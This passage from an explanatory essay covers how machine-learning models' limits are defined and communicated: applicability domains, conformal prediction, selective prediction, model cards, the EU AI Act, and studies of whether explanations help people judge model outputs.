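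A statement that a chemical is "inside the applicability domain" means little unless it names the method used to define it. Software can also combine methods in opposite ways. *GenoITS*, a set of tools for predicting DNA damage, enlarges the domain by accepting a chemical if any one of four methods does. The OECD's guidance describes a four-stage procedure that makes the domain smaller, because a chemical has to pass every stage.

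Chemical knowledge can reveal limits that none of these calculations would find. Many esters act as narcotics in water animals, and adding a halogen atom such as chlorine to a simple hydrocarbon chain doesn't change how the chain acts. But an ester with a halogen atom right next to its carbonyl group is far more toxic, because it reacts with large molecules in the animal. Its descriptors may look ordinary, but a chemist who knows the mechanism can exclude such esters by a rule. That rule states a limit using an explanation of the chemistry, not of the model. Knowing a mechanism can also extend the domain, and the OECD's guidance accepts that a model whose domain rests on mechanisms may predict reliably beyond the range of its training data.

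When the underlying mechanism is unknown, developers can measure how a model's error changes with distance from its training data. Schultz and his colleagues tested models on data increasingly unlike the training data and found that errors generally grew as the density of nearby training data fell. The models' estimates of their own uncertainty also became less accurate. A developer can then set the threshold where the error becomes unacceptable, so that it rests on observed outcomes as well as distance. The researchers emphasise that no single definition of the domain is correct, and they tried four. One difficulty they mention is that a model can be right by luck about a case far from its training data, so groups of cases are a better guide than single ones.

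*ToxLens* (2026) predicted toxicity better, on average, for molecules that were more similar to its training set. When test molecules were sorted into four groups by similarity, the average AUROC (where 0.5 is guessing) rose from 0.77 for the least similar group to 0.86 for the most similar. It rose from 0.71 to 0.96 for one kind of toxicity but hardly changed for another. The paper warns against using similarity as a fixed rule for each molecule.

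Developers often ignore the requirement to state a model's domain. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* found that 32 of the thyroid disruption models it covered, about 37%, had no explicit domain. Regulators, meanwhile, have become more demanding about individual predictions. Under the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), assessors have to check whether each substance is inside the model's domain, though the framework doesn't prescribe a method for defining it. If a substance is clearly outside, they should disregard the prediction unless someone gives a good reason to use it. Predictions near the boundary need a closer look.

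### Ranges that contain the right answer

An applicability domain sorts inputs into those inside it and those outside it. Conformal prediction instead gives each output a range that contains the right answer with a chosen probability. The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs calibration cases, which are cases with known answers that developers didn't use for training.

Suppose the courier firm has 99 calibration trips and wants its ranges to be right 90% of the time. It does the following:

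1. Calculate the gap between the model's estimate and the actual time for each of the 99 trips.
2. Sort the gaps from smallest to largest.
3. Take the gap in position 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. Say it is 6 minutes.
4. For each new trip, report the model's estimate plus or minus 6 minutes.

This works because, if every ordering of the new trip and the other 99 is equally likely, the new trip's gap is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the range contains the actual time. In general, as *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) sets out, the range contains the actual value with probability at least 1 − α, given n calibration cases and a target of 1 − α. If no two scores are equal, this probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

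The argument works for any model, however complicated or inaccurate, though a poor model gets wide ranges. The argument requires only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when the firm draws all of them at random from the same source. People often call the guarantee "distribution-free", but *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) argues that this isn't entirely true because exchangeability is a strong condition.

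The guarantee is also an average over all trips, so a dispatcher who handles the long ones can't rely on it. If 90% of trips are short and their ranges are right 98% of the time, the ranges for the long trips could be right only 18% of the time and the overall rate would still be 90%.

The 60 km trip isn't exchangeable with the calibration trips, which were 1 to 20 km. The model estimates 35 minutes, so the range is 29 to 41 minutes, but the trip takes 100 minutes. The range is just as narrow as the one for an 8 km trip, so it gives no sign of a problem.

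*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) offers one of several partial solutions, for cases where the mix of inputs changes but their relation to the right answer doesn't. If long trips were 10% of the calibration trips and are 50% of new ones, each long calibration trip gets a weight of 5 and each short one a weight of about 0.56. The firm has to know these ratios or estimate them from many new trips, but it doesn't need to know how long those trips took. When the calibration set contains too few trips like the new one, the method returns an infinite range, which is useless for planning a delivery but correctly reflects the lack of relevant data.

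Reweighting doesn't help if the city lowers its speed limits, because the relation between distance and time has changed. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for gradual change that gives more weight to some calibration cases, such as recent ones, which limits how far the success rate can fall below its target. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a weaker guarantee for arbitrary and unknown changes, which holds only on average over a long series of cases. The software adjusts its ranges after each case, so it needs the right answer soon afterwards, as when a firm's drivers report every delivery time. A hospital that waits years to learn whether a diagnosis was right could not use this method.

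### Models that decline to answer

In selective prediction, a model answers only when some score, usually its confidence, is high enough. Researchers describe the result by the share of cases the model answers, called "coverage", and the error rate on those cases. (This coverage is different from the coverage of an anchor or of a conformal range.) Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong. If it declines the 300 images it is least confident about, and these include 80 of the errors, it answers 70% of the images with an error rate of 20/700, or about 3%.

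Developers can turn this into a guarantee by choosing the threshold on cases with known answers. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) guaranteed with 99.9% probability that a network's error rate on ImageNet photographs would be at most 2%, and the network still answered almost 60% of them. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top five. As with conformal prediction, the guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as those used to choose the threshold.

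Confidence is a poor basis for declining unfamiliar cases, because a model can be very confident about them. *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025) used one model to invent molecules and another to predict whether they would smell. The second model gave 18,992 of the molecules a probability above 99%, but nearly a third of these were outside its applicability domain. A rule based on confidence would have accepted even those. The paper concludes that developers have to check separately whether each molecule is within the domain.

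### A warning light

Elton's "warning light" is a separate software check that compares each input with the training data before anyone uses the output, and alerts the user if the input is too different. For example, it could flag inputs outside the convex hull of the training data. If inputs have very many dimensions, he suggests reducing the number first. He also wants the system to report how uncertain it is about both its decision and its explanation.

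Materials scientists already use tools that flag predictions outside a model's domain. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) describes online models that label each new prediction as in-domain or out-of-domain, using the density method of Schultz and colleagues. One of the thresholds is the point where the model starts to do worse than a naive model. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) automatically gives flagged materials a lower priority for computationally demanding follow-up calculations.

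This saves money, but the materials or molecules that researchers most want to find may be unlike any they know. In the work on odorants, the share of molecules inside the domain fell steadily as novelty increased, so a filter would mostly keep the least novel molecules. The domain also doesn't indicate other kinds of risk, since 81% of the chemically reactive molecules that the researchers identified were inside it.

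A warning light can check only the inputs it receives. The courier model's only input is distance, so a light would miss the 8 km trip in a snowstorm. It might also flag a 22 km trip for which the model is accurate. Developers can count both kinds of mistake on cases with known answers, and a light is hard to interpret without these counts.

### Explaining the warning

A warning without a reason gives users no idea what to do next. Without extra work, simple domain checks can also identify the descriptor that is out of range, as Yousefzadeh and Cao's method does.

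For images or records with many features, the reason is harder to state. CLUE, which Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues proposed in *Getting a CLUE* (2020), looks for a similar input that the model would be more certain about. It is a counterfactual explanation, except that the change lowers the model's uncertainty instead of producing a particular output. Slightly simplified, the software looks for the input x′ that minimises

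> H(x′) + d(x′, x)

where H is the model's uncertainty about an input and d is the distance from the actual input x. A network that has learned to generate realistic examples supplies the candidates for x′, which keeps the search away from meaningless patterns of pixels. Suppose a model can't decide whether a handwritten digit is a 4 or a 9. CLUE might return the same digit with the gap at the top closed, which the model confidently reads as a 9. The user can see that the gap was the problem and ask the writer, or look at the digit again.

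CLUE depends on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, H. If a model is confidently wrong, H is already low and CLUE has nothing to explain. Making the model more certain about a handwritten digit also doesn't make it more accurate, because the writer may have meant a different digit, such as a 4.

A warning that a model is uncertain needs a separate explanation from the model's output. A loan model might refuse an applicant mainly because of low income but be uncertain because its training data included few applicants of that age. LIME or SHAP applied to the refusal would identify income. To find the source of the uncertainty, a developer has to apply the explanation method to the uncertainty estimate. The resulting explanation, like any other post-hoc explanation, is valid only within a limited domain.

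### When a warning helps and when an explanation does

A warning is better for a 60 km trip because even someone who knows nothing about deliveries can use it. Software can also act on the warning, for instance by sending the trip to a person, and the firm can measure how often the warning is right.

The newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting" is the opposite case. Its held-out messages resembled the training messages, so a warning light, a conformal range and selective prediction would all have missed the problem, which the explanations revealed by showing the word. A warning light might have gone off once the classifier was applied to web pages, but it couldn't have shown the developers which words to remove.

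Elton's proposal to provide both a warning and an explanation is sensible, since they reveal different faults. But neither detects a change such as lower speed limits, which shows up only in new delivery times, so a system with both still needs regular checks against real outcomes.

### Model cards

All these methods produce a result for each input. Developers can also describe a model's limits in a document that users read before using the model.

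*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed a standard format for documenting a model. A card lists the model's intended and out-of-scope uses, describes the test data, and reports performance for different groups of people and conditions. The example card for a classifier that detects smiles in photographs gives error rates by age and gender. It lists emotion detection as out of scope because the labels record only how a face looks. It also states that the test data have no labels for skin type, so readers know that performance has not been checked across skin types.

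Reporting results separately by group is an improvement on reporting a single test error, but developers still choose which groups and conditions to report. The format doesn't require them to state a tolerance or a boundary, and "not for emotion detection" limits the model's purpose, not its inputs. A user with a badly lit photograph may find nothing in the card about whether the classifier works on it.

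Engineers who simulate physical systems have a stricter tradition of stating a model's limits. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers specify four domains: the conditions under which they check the code, fit the model to a particular system, test it against reality, and use it. In the paper's example, researchers might fit a model of Greenland's Humboldt Glacier to recent measurements of the ice's speed and test it against the last decade's changes, but use it to predict how much ice the glacier will have lost by 2100. If developers write down the domains of testing and use, readers can see how far the intended use goes beyond the evidence. A model card with separate entries for "tested on" and "intended for" allows the same comparison only if both entries are specific enough.

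### Operational design domains

Car makers have to be more specific, because an automated car has to detect when it is leaving the conditions it was designed for and alert the driver to take over. These conditions, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day, are called the operational design domain. The original 2020 version of UN Regulation No. 157 allowed automated lane keeping at up to 60 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A later amendment raised the maximum speed.

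In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define the domain by listing operating parameters and their ranges. For a camera system that finds runways, the list might include the distance to the runway, the angle of approach and the visibility. Developers can then check whether their training data cover these ranges, and they can monitor the parameters during flight.

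These are the most precise of the written statements, but they describe where a system is supposed to work, and tests have to show that it does. They are also written in terms that people use, while a network receives pixels. A car at 50 km/h on a permitted road in good weather is inside its design domain even if an overturned lorry ahead is unlike anything in the training images. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) says much of the difficulty arises because data, not written instructions, largely determine how such a component behaves. Its seven main challenges for certifying machine learning in aircraft, trains and cars include specifying what the component should do and making sure that the data are representative.

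### Article 13 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act turns part of this practice into a general legal duty. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. Under Article 13, the company that provides such a system has to supply instructions for use to the organisations that deploy it. The instructions have to include:

- the system's intended purpose
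- the accuracy that the provider has tested for and that users can expect, with any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it
- where appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups of people
- where appropriate, specifications for the input data

The duty isn't in effect yet. It was due to apply to uses such as credit and hiring from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including credit and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

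Article 13 is less precise than either the chemists' principles or the driving regulation. It requires providers to state a system's accuracy and the circumstances that affect it, but not to meet a set tolerance, draw a boundary around the inputs or have the system check each new case. A lender's supplier could probably comply by writing that it tested the system on applicants aged 25 to 60 and that accuracy may be lower for others. That statement would be useful, but it could leave out a group that is missing from the data even though its members' ages are within the range, as the medical model described earlier shows. Technical standards could make the duty more exact, and delays in writing them were one reason for the postponement.

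The instructions also go to the lender, not the applicant. Under Article 86, an applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The article doesn't require the lender to add that the supplier never tested the system for the applicant's group.

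## Do people judge a model's outputs better when they see explanations?

Someone who receives an explanation under Article 86, or a lender who reads a supplier's instructions, still has to decide whether to accept the system's output. Researchers study such decisions by showing people a model's predictions, varying what other information they get, and recording what they decide. Explanations often make people more likely to agree with a model, which helps only when the model is right.

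### Measuring reliance

People rely on a model appropriately if they follow its output when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Following a wrong output is over-reliance, and overruling a right one is under-reliance.

Reliance is a behavior, while trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. For example, in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) had 196 people rate classifiers of handwritten digits and checked whether the better classifiers got higher ratings. Comparing ratings this way can show whether people tell a good model from a bad one, but a user with only one model needs to know which of its outputs to doubt. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments up to 2025, finds that researchers also confuse appropriate reliance with reliance of any kind.

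Counting how often people agree with a model isn't enough, because they might have given the same answer without it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) points out that we can't separate the two cases without knowing how people perform before they see the advice. Many experiments therefore ask for an answer, show the model's output and ask again. The informative cases are those in which exactly one of the two was right at first:

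| First answer | Model | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) and several other studies turn these counts into two scores:

> relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + under-reliance)

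> relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

Both measures run from 0 to 1. We need both because someone who always follows the model scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also reports how often people switch to the model's answer after disagreeing with it, and how accurate they are in those cases.

If the answer is a number, researchers can measure reliance with the weight of advice, which is the distance someone moves from their first estimate divided by the distance between that estimate and the model's. A dispatcher who guesses 40 minutes, sees the model's estimate of 50 and settles on 45 has a weight of advice of 0.5. This doesn't show whether the dispatcher was right to move. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that studies often address this by measuring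 reliance on good and bad outputs separately.

### Is the usual definition coherent?

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of over-reliance leads to contradictions. In many experiments, people with a model's help do worse than the model alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. But when researchers apply the definition to the same data, they find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong outputs, so they conclude that people relied on the model too much.

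Under the definition, the quality of each decision depends on its outcome, which people can't know when they decide. Suppose a dispatcher and a model both predict whether deliveries will be late, and they disagree on 100 trips. The model is right about 45 of the 50 trips on ordinary days, but only 10 of the 50 on snowy days. The dispatcher is right whenever the model is wrong, since there are only two possible answers.

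If the dispatcher's only clue is the weather, the best policy is to follow the model on ordinary days and overrule it in snow. This gets 45 + 40 = 85 trips right. The dispatcher's relative AI reliance is then 45/55, or 0.82, and relative self-reliance is 40/45, or 0.89. Both scores are below 1, even though nobody with the same information could have done better.

Guo and colleagues instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who knows how often the person and the model are right in each kind of case. They define the reliance level as the probability of following the model when it and the person disagree. The appropriate level is the rational decision-maker's, which is 50% here. Their baseline is the score from always following whichever of the two is right more often overall. Here the baseline is 55 correct trips, from always following the model.

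Now suppose a real dispatcher follows the model on 40 of the ordinary days and 30 of the snowy ones. On average, this gets 59 trips right. Someone who also followed the model 70 times, but chose the best 70, would get 73. This divides the dispatcher's loss into two parts:

> reliance loss = (85 − 73) ÷ (85 − 55) = 40%

> discrimination loss = (73 − 59) ÷ (85 − 55) = 47%

The first part comes from following the model too often, and the second, the discrimination loss, comes from following it on the wrong trips. The two parts need different remedies. Guo and colleagues suggest that telling people a model's accuracy might correct a mistaken belief about how often it is right. Information about a model's domain of competence, such as "unreliable in snow", should mainly reduce the discrimination loss.

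This measure is better but harder to use, because researchers can't easily work out what a rational decision-maker would conclude from a photograph or a long text.

Guo and colleagues also remark in a footnote that explanations can't change what their rational decision-maker does, because an explanation adds no information beyond the case and the model's output. That is true of someone who already knows where the model tends to fail. Real users don't know this, but they can learn something about the model from an explanation, as people did when they saw that the newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting".

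### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran the most careful experiments on whether people notice a model's errors on unusual cases, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They published their hypotheses, then ran four randomised experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model.

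In the first experiment, some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Another group had no model. Everyone with a model saw the same predictions for the ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, however many bedrooms there were. To exploit this, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's prediction for it was far too high, and they measured how far people's own estimates differed from that prediction.

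People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting what the model would say. But they followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw a formula corrected the model's error less than those who didn't. The later experiments varied the conditions:

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the error |
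|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before learning of the model | No significant difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People no longer had to predict the model's output | Worse |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the odd mix of rooms | No significant difference |

The harm was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second and fourth, by a rough conversion from the test statistics. These effects are modest, but they are in the opposite direction from what advocates of transparency would expect.

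An unfaithful explanation can't be to blame, because the formula was the model itself. Its domain as an explanation therefore had no limit, and anyone could have used it to work out that two extra bathrooms added $700,000. The researchers used the formula this way when they designed the apartment, but they were looking for inputs on which the model would fail, while the participants were trying to estimate a price. An explanation may therefore help a developer who searches for failures in advance more than it helps a user who is working on a particular case.

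Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked the odd mix of rooms because the formula gave them too much to look at. The warning removed the disadvantage, which fits this account. The third experiment also fits, but in that one people made their final estimate while seeing their own first guess instead of their guess at the model's prediction, and this change could have pulled their estimates away from the model's.

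The participants would also have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) gave 127 people a diagnostic aid for a detection task. Its subtitle describes a similar failure, in which people use aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful. A display that makes people more sceptical of everything could therefore make their decisions worse.

### Defendants younger than any in the training data

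An apartment with one odd feature is easy to spot. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) instead tested whole groups of cases that were missing from the training data. They thought earlier experiments had favoured the models because researchers had drawn the test cases from the same source as the training cases. People might contribute more on cases unlike the training data.

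Two of their three tasks used records of American defendants. In one, participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, and in the other, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The researchers trained the models only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26 and treated younger ones as out-of-distribution. In the third task, participants read a short biography and chose which of five professions the person had. The researchers trained that model only on biographies of at least 281 characters.

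Each task had 1,296 participants, divided among six conditions. One group had no help. The others saw different combinations of explanations during training and testing, with or without the model's predictions at the end. Static explanations highlighted the features that mattered most. Interactive ones also let people change a defendant's age or delete a word and watch the prediction change. These are the accuracies of unaided people and the model:

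| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, people with help did worse than the model alone in every task and condition. On unfamiliar cases the gap was smaller, but no group beat the model by a statistically significant margin. For defendants, the gap seems to have shrunk because the model's performance dropped more than people's. In the table, unaided people did about 5 points worse with young defendants, while the model did 9 to 13 points worse, leaving it not much better than chance.

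For defendants, participants agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. But Liu and colleagues counted agreement in all six conditions, including those in which participants never saw the model's predictions for the test cases and so couldn't have doubted them. The lower agreement therefore may not mean that participants sensed the model's limits. For professions, overall agreement was higher on unfamiliar cases, although the model was less accurate on them.

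Interactive explanations didn't improve accuracy, although participants who judged defendants found them more useful than static ones. Participants who used interactive explanations were also more likely to fixate on age and race, and they made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model. In a pilot study, one participant rejected the model's prediction because the explanation linked drug offences with breaking the terms of release, and the participant considered such offences minor. People judged the explanation by their existing beliefs, which were unreliable in this task.

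The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, because no group saw the predictions without them. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared people who saw predictions with and without explanations, using beer reviews, book reviews and questions from law school admission tests. They chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. Liu and colleagues report that unaided people scored about 82% on beer reviews, compared with the model's 84%, and about 58% on the law questions, compared with the model's 65%.

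In these tasks, people working with the model performed better than either the model or people working alone. But showing explanations gave no further improvement over showing only the model's prediction and its confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Most of these participants were lay people hired online, and experts might use explanations better. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* by interviewing 11 data scientists and then surveying 197. They studied two common tools, one of which was SHAP. Many of the data scientists trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some took the existence of a chart as a sign that the model was ready to use.

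### Telling people where a model fails

In the apartment experiment, warning people that a case was unusual, and in what way, improved their estimates whether or not they saw the formula. *Warnings and Endorsements* studies such messages in more detail, again with numerical predictions.

A sensible user would adjust a model's predictions more on cases unlike the training data than on ordinary ones. Participants who saw a mixture of both adjusted the two kinds too similarly. Their estimates were 143% to 176% further from the best possible estimates than were those of participants who saw only one kind. This resembles Guo and colleagues' discrimination loss, since people could adjust well to one kind of case but could not tell the two apart.

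A warning on unusual cases reduced the distance from the best estimate by 35% on average, and an "endorsement" on ordinary cases reduced it by 28%. Using both reduced it by 49%. They also worked for cases just outside the range of the training data, which matters because users are less likely to spot those cases on their own.

These are large improvements for such a simple message. But in both studies, the researchers knew which features would be unusual and could design the messages around them. *Warnings and Endorsements* also tested people on cases where larger adjustments were the right response. A warning about an unusual case that the model handles well, such as the 22 km trip, could lead people to make a good prediction worse.

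Developers can also tell people a model's average accuracy. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that lay people's trust depended on both the accuracy they were told and the accuracy they observed. But an average doesn't help people decide whether to trust the model less on a snowy trip than on an ordinary one.

To judge a model's outputs well, people need to learn its error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had people find defective products on an assembly line with help from a simulated assistant whose failures the researchers controlled. People worked with it more successfully when a few features were enough to describe its failures, and when it failed consistently in those cases instead of only sometimes.

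A dispatcher could quickly learn that a model is wrong whenever it snows, but would find it much harder to learn that it is wrong on about half of evening trips over 12 km in the snow. A developer might therefore reasonably choose a slightly less accurate model if its failures were easier to describe. The assembly line was an artificial task, though, and an image classifier's failures may have no short description.

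People can also learn a boundary from examples. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, have people solve selected cases and then help them generalise to the rest of the domain. Choosing the cases carefully matters because a user who waits for failures to occur may not see a rare kind for months. The lessons can also be put into words, for instance by telling a driver's assistant to ignore a model's output on motorways at night. Such an instruction states part of the model's domain of competence, and people may keep applying it after the developer changes the model.

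### Answers from language models

A language model can write an explanation for any answer, and its explanations read like those of a person who knows the subject. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared a model's internal confidence in its answers with people's confidence that those answers were right after reading the model's explanations. The researchers calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to its answers.

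People overestimated the accuracy of the answers. The model's internal confidence was also better than people's judgment at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.

The researchers then changed the wording of the explanations to sound less certain when the model's internal confidence was low. This narrowed both gaps. The explanations now conveyed a measurement of uncertainty that users couldn't otherwise see. Like CLUE, this method doesn't help when the model's confidence is high but its answer is wrong.

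In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied what else might help, including through an experiment with 308 people. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject, but a wrong answer may come with a consistent explanation.

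Both teams studied models that developers have since replaced. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but the remaining mistakes aren't necessarily easier to spot, and people who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one.

### Why don't explanations help more?

People may treat an explanation as a sign of competence. A colleague who can give reasons usually knows more than one who can't, and people may assume the same of a model without examining its reasons. If so, explanations should increase agreement with right and wrong outputs alike, and longer explanations should increase it more, as Bansal, Steyvers, Kim and their colleagues found. This assumption would also explain why the data scientists were reassured by charts they couldn't describe.

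The apartment experiments fit this account less well. In the first experiment, people who saw the simple formula reported slightly more confidence in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they followed its predictions no more closely on ordinary apartments. The difference in confidence wasn't significant in the second experiment. A table of coefficients may be less persuasive than fluent prose.

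According to another account, checking an explanation takes effort, and people often decide that it isn't worth it. Showing more detail should then make their judgments worse, while directing their attention to the relevant part should help. The apartment experiments support this. The eight-feature formula, which gave people the most to read, led to the worst estimates in the first two experiments, and the warning removed the formula's disadvantage. Guo and colleagues mention a related remedy, "cognitive forcing", in which the task is designed so that people have to think before they accept an answer.

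But lack of effort can't be the whole problem. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, people with interactive explanations spent about 12 minutes predicting whether defendants would reoffend, compared with 7 for the others, and were no more accurate.

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people check whether the answer is right. If a model solves a maze and draws its route, anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is much easier than solving the maze. A list of the features that influenced a prediction about a defendant doesn't let people check the prediction, because whether it is right depends on something that hasn't happened yet.

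On this account, sources should help people reject a language model's wrong answers, as Kim and colleagues found, because readers can check them. The apartment formula shouldn't help much, since it lets people check the model's arithmetic but not whether the price is right. The account's prediction for the biographies is less clear. Highlighting "surgery" directs readers to evidence they can judge, yet people with help still did much worse than the model alone. Perhaps the five professions were too similar for readers to tell them apart by the highlighted words.

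The account doesn't yet cover the newsgroup classifier. Seeing the word "Posting" let people check whether the classifier had a good reason for its label, and so whether it was likely to work on other messages. It didn't help them check whether a given message was about atheism, and the classifier may well have labelled that message correctly. The students who saw snow highlighted behind the wolves could likewise judge whether the model was likely to work on other images. In both cases people were judging a model over many inputs, while the participants in most of the experiments above had to accept or reject one output at a time.
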